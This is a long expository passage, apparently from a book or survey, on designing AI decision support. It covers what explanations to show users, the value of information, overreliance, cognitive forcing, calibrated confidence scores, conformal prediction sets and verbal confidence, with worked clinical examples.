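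It is better to ask users directly, as Liao, Pribić and colleagues recommend in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021). They tried this with a team building a model to predict which patients would suffer events such as an unplanned hospital admission. Nine doctors and research nurses described how they assessed risk, imagined working with the model, and listed the questions they would need answered to find it useful and trustworthy. The interviewers also asked why each question mattered and what a good answer would look like. The team then grouped the 54 resulting questions, chose which groups to prioritise, and looked for a method that could answer each.

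One participant asked what doctors had done for patients who had the same risk profile and did well, because she wanted to know what would work for patients like hers. The team classed this as a "how to be that" question, which their guide suggests answering with a counterfactual. But a counterfactual only shows what would change the model's prediction, which may not help the patient. In the pneumonia model, for example, developing asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk. To answer the participant's question, the team would need evidence about treatments, which a risk model does not contain.

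The number of questions also depended on the person. The participant who asked about successful treatments had worked extensively with AI systems and asked 12 questions, while others asked as few as three. Users may not ask for information they do not know could exist, and they may ask for information that would not help them. The designer can therefore use the list of questions to find candidates for what to show, but still has to test them.

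### Whether the item could change a decision

In the earlier example, the physician and the model each judge the same 1,000 patients. She is right about 700, and the model about 800. Suppose the designer can add a warning that appears for 250 of these patients, perhaps because they differ from the ones in the training data.

| | Cases | Physician right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 250 | 180 | 130 |
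| **No warning** | 750 | 520 | 670 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |

If the physician follows her own judgement when the warning appears and follows the model otherwise, she is right 180 + 670 = 850 times. The warning can add as many as 50 correct decisions.

A different warning might also pick out 250 cases in which the model does badly, but with the model right in 150 of them and the physician right in 140. The model's accuracy would be 60% on these cases and 87% on the rest, so the warning would correctly identify cases where the model is less reliable. It would still gain nothing if the physician could only choose between her own answer and the model's, since she would do best to accept the model's anyway. If she can also order a blood test that gives the right answer in 240 of the 250 cases, the same warning can raise the total number of correct answers from 800 to 890, using 250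 tests. The list of actions has to come first because the warning's value depends on what the physician can do.

The physician may not always heed the first warning. If she heeds it in only a random half of the 250 cases, the gain falls from 50 to 25. The warnings may also make her doubt the model in general. If she starts to follow her own judgement in a random fifth of the 750 cases without a warning, she loses 30 right decisions, because the model is right in 150 more of those 750 cases than she is. If both happen, she is right 795 times, fewer than if she had never seen a warning and had always followed the model.

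The designer also has to account for the time spent reading. Suppose the display has a status line on every case, which takes 15 seconds to read and reads either "unusual patient" or "no known problem". Over 1,000 cases the physician spends 250 minutes reading it, or five minutes for each of the 50 extra right decisions. If the line appears only on the 250 unusual cases, the time falls to 75 seconds for each extra right decision. Whether the benefit justifies the time depends on what else she could do with it and on how much harm a wrong decision does.

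### The value of information

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give this reasoning a general form. They start with a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. In their example, a person who leaves the umbrella at home and gets rained on loses 100 points, one who carries it on a dry day loses 50, and the other two combinations cost nothing. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the decision with the best expected payoff. If *R*(*V*) is this person's average payoff after seeing the information *V*, and *R*(∅) the average payoff after seeing nothing, the value of the information is

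*R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that it rains on 30% of days. With no other information, the ideal person loses an average of 0.7 × 50 = 35 points by carrying the umbrella and 0.3 × 100 = 30 by leaving it, so she leaves it. Suppose also that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that it rains on 50% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones. If she knows whether it is cloudy, she takes the umbrella on cloudy mornings, losing 25 points on average, and leaves it on clear ones, losing 10. Her average loss falls from 30 points to 17.5, so the information is worth 12.5 points a day. A thermometer that only moved her estimate of the chance of rain between 28% and 32% would be worth nothing, because she would leave the umbrella either way.

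A person who already looks out of the window gains nothing from a display of clouds. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure what an item adds to the decisions people already make. If *D* stands for those decisions, the additional value is

*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*).

To estimate an item's value, a designer needs records of past cases that include people's decisions, the candidate item and the true outcomes. The designer fits one model that predicts the outcome from the decisions alone and another that uses both the decisions and the item, works out the best choice under each, and compares the payoffs. The method can also value an item in a single case. Information about the clouds is worth 25 points on a cloudy morning, when it changes the decision, and nothing on a clear one.

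The results are upper limits, because real users are not ideal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that people may misread a model's advice or give it too much or too little weight. It adds that a better score on a standard test shows only that the model's advice has become more valuable by itself. An assisted user relies on the combined value of the advice and her own information. For example, a new sepsis model that does better only on patients whom physicians already recognise would score higher but help physicians no more than the old one.

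Guo and colleagues applied their measure to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or computer-made fakes. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information the researchers had recorded, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their final judgements still contained only about 30%. Designers of a display for these users should probably help them make better use of the prediction before adding anything to it. The display could also point out flickering faces, a sign of a fake that the analysis showed people had used less fully than the model had.

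In a second test, 421 people each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The researchers gave two of the six features meaningless names, "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that participants could make little use of them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Noise in the first model's inputs kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but by the researchers' measure the first could add about 1.8 times as much to people's own guesses.

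The second model helped people slightly more, cutting their average error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the first. The choice of explanation made a larger difference. With the first model, listing how much each feature had moved the prediction was no better than giving no explanation (5.88 points against 5.96). When the display also highlighted the features through which the model could add most to people's own judgement, the error fell by 6.94 points. The gain of about one point is modest, and the researchers deliberately designed the experiment so that the model had information that people lacked. But the result supports choosing information for what it adds to the user's knowledge, and not just for how much it influenced the model.

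### Whether the item makes the answer easier to check

A display can also help by reducing the time and effort a user needs to check whether an output is right. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions mainly in this way. They compare two displays that both highlight a passage of text. In one, a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, so the user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, a program labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, which the user can find out only by reading the whole text.

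In the film review, the model reached a wrong answer for a plausible reason, but a model can also reach a right answer for an implausible one. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, the physician is right to be suspicious, but the patient may still have cancer. The physician must then make the diagnosis from scratch, so the display has saved her no work.

This argument makes fidelity less important than it might seem. An explanation that misdescribes the model's calculation can be useful if it lets the user confirm the answer. The numerical weights of a large linear model describe its calculation exactly, but they don't let the user confirm the answer. Fok and Weld confine the claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help a user learn a model's strengths and weaknesses over time.

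In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments that gave people a model's advice with an explanation. They judged that the explanation did not let people check the advice in 24 of these, and 21 of the 24 showed no complementary performance. The other three showed it, but people also achieved it when they saw only the advice and the model's confidence. All five results with checkable explanations showed complementary performance. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. The tasks also differed. Those with checkable explanations were mazes and questions with definite answers, while many of the others involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The list therefore cannot show whether the explanations or the tasks caused the difference in performance.

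In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) kept the task the same and varied the explanation. They assumed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Suppose a maze takes five minutes to solve, and a person can check a program's proposed path in 20 seconds. If the path is right 80% of the time, a person who checks every path and solves the maze only when the path fails spends an average of 20 + 0.2 × 300 = 80 seconds. If checking takes four minutes, the average is 240 + 0.2 × 300 = 300 seconds, the same as ignoring the program. A user in a hurry may then prefer to accept the path unchecked.

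Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the proposed path drawn on the maze. In the first study, with 340 participants, the path made no detectable difference to overreliance (accepting wrong suggestions) in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which were the hardest to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

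The researchers then gave other participants the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the drawing, and about as many as those who had no explanation. Since the words and the drawing contained the same route, the difference must come from how much effort each took to use. In a small exploratory study, the drawn path changed colour after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

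Motivation also mattered. Among 114 participants, a 50-cent bonus for each correct maze led to less overreliance than a one-cent bonus. In a final study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

These experiments show that an easy check can reduce overreliance, but the researchers designed the task to make a check possible. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall. Few real errors are this obvious. A false sepsis alert may come with a list of measurements that are all correct and abnormal. Even in the maze, a path that hits a wall proves only that this route fails, since another route to the same exit may exist. Fok and Weld also expect one path to be of little help when the user must decide which of three exits has the shortest route. The user would need to see the best path to each exit,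 so a designer has to show evidence about the alternatives as well as the answer.

When an outcome depends partly on chance, as loan repayment does, no display can confirm the prediction. A loan officer can still verify some of what went into it, for example by comparing the recorded income with a payslip or noticing that the model has treated a student's summer job as permanent work. Showing such facts next to their sources makes these errors easier to catch, but it doesn't help with later events, such as the borrower losing his job next year.

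### Cutting the list

Several items may pass these tests, but showing all of them can make them less useful. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach report an experiment on apartment prices in which people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because of information overload.

Liao and colleagues cite Miller's review of social-science research, which found that people often explain an event by naming just one or two causes from what may be an infinite number. People also tend to explain why one thing happened instead of another. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach illustrate this with a fever, which fits pneumonia better than it fits a common cold. A designer can use such contrasts to shorten the list of findings shown to a user. If a physician is wondering whether a patient has sepsis or is only dehydrated, a high temperature is more useful to show than a fast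 pulse, which is common in both conditions.

The program usually has no information about which alternative the user has in mind. One of the IBM interviewees worked on software that predicted clothing sales. An explanation method gave the boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers would not sell, but the interviewee wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. A display can let the user name the alternative, although this adds a step.

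A designer might instead show only the reasons that users consider relevant, which makes an explanation shorter and more familiar but can hide the model's mistakes. Physicians would probably not list asthma among the reasons for a low risk of death from pneumonia. If the designer left it out, the remaining reasons would look sensible, and physicians would lose the one visible sign that the estimate was wrong. A safer rule is to drop what users already know and keep what would surprise them, as long as it affected the output.

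Any selection involves value judgements, even when it is based on a calculation. In the umbrella example, a person lost twice as many points for getting wet as for carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, which made knowing about the clouds worth 12.5 points. If both mistakes lose 50 points, the ideal person leaves the umbrella at home on clear days and has no reason to prefer either choice on cloudy days, so knowing about the clouds is worth nothing. In a hospital, whoever decides how many false alarms are acceptable for each case of sepsis found also decides which information counts as useful. The physician, the hospital and the patient may disagree about that number.

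The people who choose what to show may also have their own interests. Liao and colleagues found that product teams worried mostly about users trusting their systems too little and wanted explanations that would increase adoption. Designers also had to deal with colleagues who wanted to protect company data or avoid legal and marketing problems. One designer described a product as a "victim of trying to be too transparent" because users had rejected it after seeing reasoning they thought was wrong. A team with these concerns will be tempted to leave out information that would help users reject a bad output. Recording why the team included or omitted each item would help people outside the team question its choices.

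### When to show it

In the IBM interviews, questions about data and output came up mainly when people were starting to use a system, while questions about a particular prediction came up when an output surprised them. This suggests covering general information in user training and keeping it available afterwards, and making the reasons for a single output easy to find when the user disagrees with it. This also avoids repeating the same facts about the training data on every patient's screen. Some general facts still need to appear with the cases they concern. A physician who learned in January that the pneumonia model handles asthma incorrectly may not remember it in June, so the reminder should appear on the screen for each patient with asthma.

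The designer can also choose whether users see the advice before or after they have thought about the case. Fok and Weld warn that people who see an explanation before forming a view tend to anchor on it, meaning they stay close to the first answer they saw. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs that interrupt this habit. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose.

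The 199 participants saw pictures of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. One group worked without help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was when it was uncertain. The remaining three groups received the same suggestions and explanations under different conditions:

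- *On demand*: participants had to click a button to see them.
- *Update*: participants first gave their own answer and could then revise it.
- *Wait*: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation at once, but participants still accepted some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use, liked less and trusted less. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so forcing designs may be less useful for people who are less inclined to think a suggestion through.

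According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people accept fewer right suggestions. Suppose that, in the thousand cases, the physician switches to the model's answer in 80% of their disagreements, whichever of them is right. She then makes 780 right decisions. If a forcing design lowers the share to 50% where the model is wrong and 70% where it is right, she makes 600 + 140 + 50 = 790. If the share where the model is right falls to 60% instead, she makes 770, which is fewer than without the design, even though it reduced overreliance by the same amount.

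Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 cases adds up to more than eight hours. If the designer already has a warning that flags the 250 cases where the physician tends to beat the model, it makes sense to impose the wait only on those, which cuts the total to about two hours. Forcing can make users look harder at a display, but Vasconcelos and colleagues' results suggest that they will get more from the effort if the display is easy to check.

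### Learning what to show to whom

The choices so far give every user the same display. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes Modiste, a program that learns which kind of help works for each person on each kind of case. The help might be a model's prediction, the opinions of several experts or nothing. For each case *x*, the best policy is to choose the help *A* with the lowest *r*(*A*, *x*), the chance that this person errs on *x* when given *A*.

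Modiste has no data on a new user, so it begins by setting all these chances to 50%. It chooses a kind of help for the first case, records whether the person answered correctly, and updates its estimates. One version takes the person's average error on the most similar earlier cases where they had the same kind of help. The program gives some preference to kinds of help it has seldom tried, so that it doesn't settle too early on whatever happened to work first. After enough cases, a person who knows biology but struggles with arithmetic might see a language model's answers only to the arithmetic questions.

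Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with simulated users and with 80 real people on two tasks. In one, people identified animals in pictures and could receive a model's prediction or a summary of other people's labels. The researchers had degraded some of the images so that each source was reliable for different animals. In the other, people answered questions on biology, mathematics, computer science and American foreign policy, with or without a language model's answer. In the simulations, Modiste performed as well as the best single form of help when personal policies had no advantage. The researchers conclude from the human experiments that personal policies are useful when people benefit from the support. The language model dated from 2022. A current one would probably answer nearly all such questions correctly, and the best policy would then be to show its answer every time.

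Modiste needs the right answer soon after each decision. That is easy to provide in a quiz, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Modiste also needs many cases from each person. With three kinds of help and five kinds of case there are 15 combinations, so 60 decisions spread evenly provide only four for each, too few to tell a 10% error rate from a 30% one. It also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, although a hospital's patients change with the seasons. With such a policy, a physician would see the model's prediction for some patients but not others, and unless the display explained why, she could easily mistake a missing prediction for a sign that the patient was well.

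## Showing how confident the model is

Designers can put a number beside a model's answer to show how likely it is to be right. A physician who sees 95% on one warning and 55% on another has a reason to look harder at the second patient. But these numbers are often inaccurate, and even an accurate one may not improve her decisions.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. A neural network that classifies chest X-rays gives each possible diagnosis a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. For raw scores of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for heart failure and 0 for a healthy chest, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The model's confidence in pneumonia is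 therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%.

These numbers look like probabilities, but they aren't calculated from how often the model is right. Training rewards the network for putting more confidence on the correct answer to each training example, even after it gets all those examples right, so its confidence can exceed its accuracy on new cases. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the softmax scores of modern neural networks are at best a rough guide to uncertainty. The scores also have to add up to 100% across the diagnoses on the list, even if the patient has a broken rib and the list doesn't include fractures.

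A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use these probabilities to measure a model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives 0.4 to C, 0.4 to the other three letters together and 0.2 to everything else, its confidence in C is 0.5.

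This doesn't work for open questions, because there are many ways to word the same answer. A low probability for "the Second World War" may only mean that "World War II" was just as likely. The researchers instead give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work that found this less accurate than reading the token probabilities. Chatbot users usually don't see any of these numbers.

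### Checking and correcting the number

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. To check this, a developer takes cases with known answers that were not used in training, groups them by the model's confidence, and counts the right answers in each group. Here are invented results for a model that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases.

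| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 250 | 160 | 64% | 6 points |
| 85% | 250 | 190 | 76% | 9 points |
| 95% | 250 | 215 | 86% | 9 points |
| 99% | 250 | 235 | 94% | 5 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size. These groups are the same size, so the average is (6 + 9 + 9 + 5) / 4 = 7.25 points. The average can hide the errors that matter most. At 99% confidence, a user would expect two or three mistakes in 250 cases, but the model makes 15.

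*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes a correction called uniform mass binning. The developer sorts the held-out cases by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. Each new case is then shown with the observed accuracy of its group instead of the model's confidence. With the groups in the table, a new case at 99% would appear as 94%, and one at 85% as 76%. Smaller groups allow finer distinctions but make each number less reliable. With only 25 cases in a group, an observed accuracy of 76% could easily be off by eight or nine points. The correction also depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones, so a hospital that changes its laboratory equipment may have to repeat it.

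A calibrated confidence score can still be uninformative. A model that is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and displays 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a physician using it learns only its overall accuracy. Binning the scores does not solve this, because it changes the numbers without making the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Why an accurate number may not help

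A confidence score helps a physician choose between her own answer and the model's only if the score is low in cases where she does better than the model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested a task where the score was not low in the cases where people did better. They gave 72 people eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age, education and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions, first alone and then with a model's help. Half of the participants saw a message saying how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar people. The researchers checked that these numbers were accurate and chose cases evenly between 50% and 100% confidence.

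Participants who saw the score followed the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, as intended, while those who didn't see it followed the model about equally often at every level of confidence. But seeing the score did not make people's final predictions detectably more accurate. People were right 65% of the time by themselves and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were hard for them too. Even when the model's confidence was low, their own judgement was no better than the model's. They seldom disagreed with it when its confidence was high, so the extra trust could change few decisions.

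In a second experiment, nine other people saw, instead of a confidence score, a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. They followed the model about equally often at all levels of the model's confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, although a group of the same size was enough to detect the confidence score's effect on how often people followed the model.

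Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez identify a different problem that arises when the user has her own information. A score can be calibrated for patients as a whole but misleading once the physician combines it with her own suspicions. Suppose a sepsis model gives 100 patients a score of 30% and another 100 a score of 60%. The table shows how many of them have sepsis.

| | Model's score 30% | Model's score 60% |
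|---|---|---|
| **Physician suspects sepsis** | 18 of 20 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| **Physician doubts it** | 12 of 80 (15%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| **All patients** | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated. But among the patients she suspects, a higher score goes with a lower chance of sepsis. This could happen if she suspects a patient with reassuring measurements only when he looks extremely ill. If a treatment is risky enough to be worthwhile only above an 80% chance of sepsis, she should treat the suspected patients who score 30% and not those who score 60%. A reasonable person is unlikely to discover this rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in some situations, anyone who puts more trust in higher scores must make worse decisions than the available information allows, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

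One proposal is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence. The physician would first record whether she suspects sepsis, and the display would then show 90%, 70%, 50% or 15%, depending on her answer and the model's original score. For patients she suspects, a higher original score would still lower the displayed number, but she would no longer have to account for this herself. The hospital would need enough past cases for every combination of answer and score, and physicians would have to enter a judgement for each patient.

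In data from four earlier tasks, people helped by a model did better than the model alone only on the task where the model's confidence scores fitted best with people's own confidence. The tasks differed in many other ways, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, varied this fit within a single card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew a card from a pile of 65. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed whether the drawn card was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing an AI's confidence that the card was red.

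The AI's confidence was calibrated in all the main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's number implied, and too many when it was less red, so their own impressions misled them. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the well-aligned groups went on to make the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group.

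Some of this difference may come from the misleading cards themselves. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the misleading cards and recalibrated the AI's numbers using other players' data. This increased the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds where the first guess was already the best.

### Forms of display

Designers have tried many ways of showing uncertainty, and each can mislead in its own way.

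| Form | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 87% confident | Looks more precise than the data may justify |
| Frequency | Right in 9 of 10 similar cases | The user may not know what counts as similar |
| Verbal label | Probably pneumonia | Readers may attach different probabilities to the same word |
| Range | 75% to 95% | The user may not know which number to act on |
| Prediction set | Pneumonia, bronchitis or heart failure | The list may not show how much likelier one answer is than another |
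| Highlighted words | A report with doubtful words shaded | The shading may mark unusual wording instead of errors |

In the census experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used frequencies because earlier work suggested that people understand them better than percentages, but did not compare the two. They also rounded to the nearest whole number out of 10, so a model with 96% confidence would appear to be right 10 times out of 10. A frequency out of 100 would still show the small risk of error.

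A range can show how much evidence a number is based on. If a model was right in 70 of 100 similar cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 61% and 79%. If it was right in 700 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 67% and 73%. Ranges also suit numerical predictions, such as house prices. For a yes-or-no decision that cannot wait, though, the user would usually act on the middle of the range. The width of the range matters more if she can delay the decision and collect more evidence.

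### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of possible answers, such as diagnoses, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any classifier.

1. She takes 99 X-rays with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each X-ray, she calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the error score is 0.3.
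3. She sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that would have an error score of 0.85 or less if it were correct. This means every diagnosis with at least 15% confidence.

If the model gives a patient 92% for pneumonia, 5% for bronchitis and 3% for heart failure, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives another patient 48%, 30%, 17% and 5% for four diagnoses, the set contains the first three. A larger set therefore means the model is less certain. If there are many possible diagnoses, all of them might fall below 15%, and this simple method would return an empty set.

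The 90th score is the right cut-off because the new patient makes 100 cases in all. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th (ignoring ties). The correct diagnosis is in the set whenever that score is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, with *n* held-out cases and an allowed error rate of α, the developer rounds (*n* + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and uses the score at that position as the cut-off.

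This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets. But new cases must resemble the held-out ones, and the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose that the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 855 of 900 ordinary patients and for 45 of 100 patients with a rare condition. Together, that is 900 of 1,000 patients, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients with the rare condition.

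Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups, such as the cases with long lists. Yet in their own experiment, they displayed the average rate above each list as the probability that this list contained the answer. Readers would naturally apply that rate to the case on the screen.

### Whether prediction sets help people

Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, or sorting names in sentences into types such as athlete or company. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers made both lists contain the right answer about equally often in each task. The prediction sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and their length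 varied with the model's uncertainty.

People shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown three answers on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. The improvement was largest when the set contained a single answer. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Prediction sets had no consistent effect on speed.

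But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so people would have done better by always accepting it than by choosing from the set. The same was true of the names task, while on the photographs people beat the model even without help. The experiment shows that lists of varying length work better than lists of three, but no group saw a single answer with a confidence score, so it doesn't show whether the lists work better than a percentage.

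*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison closer to this one, in which 599 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. People saw no prediction, the top answer with its softmax score, the top ten answers with their scores, or a prediction set with a target coverage of 95%. Twelve of each person's 16 images had heavy distortion, such as blur or artificial snow, that was absent from the model's training data.

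When distorted images were easy for the model, people were right 89.6% of the time when shown the model's top answer, 85.7% when shown its top ten, and 79.5% when shown a prediction set. The results were different for distorted images that were hard for the model.

| Hard distorted images | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (average 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
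| Longer sets (average 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The top answer was almost always wrong on these images, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction. The prediction sets had grown so long that they still contained the right label for 90% of the images. People did much better with sets averaging 30 labels than with no prediction, but sets averaging 91 labels made little difference. Length was also a problem for hard images without distortion, where people were right 74.2% of the time with sets averaging 8 labels but only 52.8% of the time with sets averaging about 51.

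The researchers had selected these images, and the guarantee did not cover the distorted ones. In other samples of distorted images, the sets contained the right label about 80% of the time. If a kind of distortion left the model confident but wrong, the sets would be short and omit the right answer, and their advantage could disappear. Overall accuracy was 66% with prediction sets, 64% with the top ten and 63% with the top answer, but the experiment contained many more distorted images than most users would meet, so these figures do not show which display would do best in ordinary use.

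A prediction set also gives the user less information to calculate with than probabilities do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision-maker to use a prediction set is not well defined. For example, three diagnoses in a set could have probabilities of 80%, 5% and 5%, or 30% each. A physician would probably treat the leading diagnosis in the first case and order more tests in the second, but she cannot distinguish the two cases from the set alone. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, a set gives very little information because it can only contain "yes", "no", both or neither. Prediction sets are more useful when there are many possible answers and the user can easily rule some of them out.

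### Highlighting doubtful words

When a model writes a page of text or code, one score for the whole page doesn't help the user find the mistakes. A natural solution is to highlight the tokens the model gave a low probability. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 programmers, who each had to correct three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. They each worked on one program without highlights, one with the low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to change.

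To make the last kind of highlight, the researchers first asked nine other people to correct the same code, with six working on each program. They then highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
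| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens was no more helpful than showing plain code. Programmers worked faster when highlights were based on other people's changes rather than on probability, and they found those highlights more useful. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, since the study had only 30 participants.

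Low probability is a poor sign of error because a model can be unsure how to write something without being wrong. There are many acceptable names for a new variable, so each has a low probability. In a program for converting numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return". The only mistake the programmers had to fix to pass the tests was an extra zero, and the highlights based on other people's changes marked exactly that. However, the program still had another error, which the tests did not cover and a programmer who looked only at the highlight would have missed.

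The successful highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, which a real tool could not count on. A company might instead train a model on records of programmers' edits, but its predictions would probably be less accurate. The code came from Codex in June 2022, so its mistakes don't indicate which mistakes current coding models make. The difference between unlikely wording and a likely error still applies to current models, because it follows from how language models assign probabilities.

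### Confidence in words

Chatbot users mostly judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues ran experiments with 301 people to measure how much the wording misleads them. Participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants knew too little about the academic subjects to judge those answers for themselves.

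People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' own token probabilities were also a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the models instead began their explanations with words expressing low, medium or high confidence, and this wording matched the token probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

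The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated the accuracy of these answers however they were worded. That expectation does not explain why longer explanations made people more confident, or why matching the wording to the model's confidence helped.

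The choice of phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening words.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

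"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same, but their results differ by 32 percentage points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so smaller differences may be due to chance. People relied on the two doubtful answers equally rarely, although only one began with "I", perhaps because both included "maybe".

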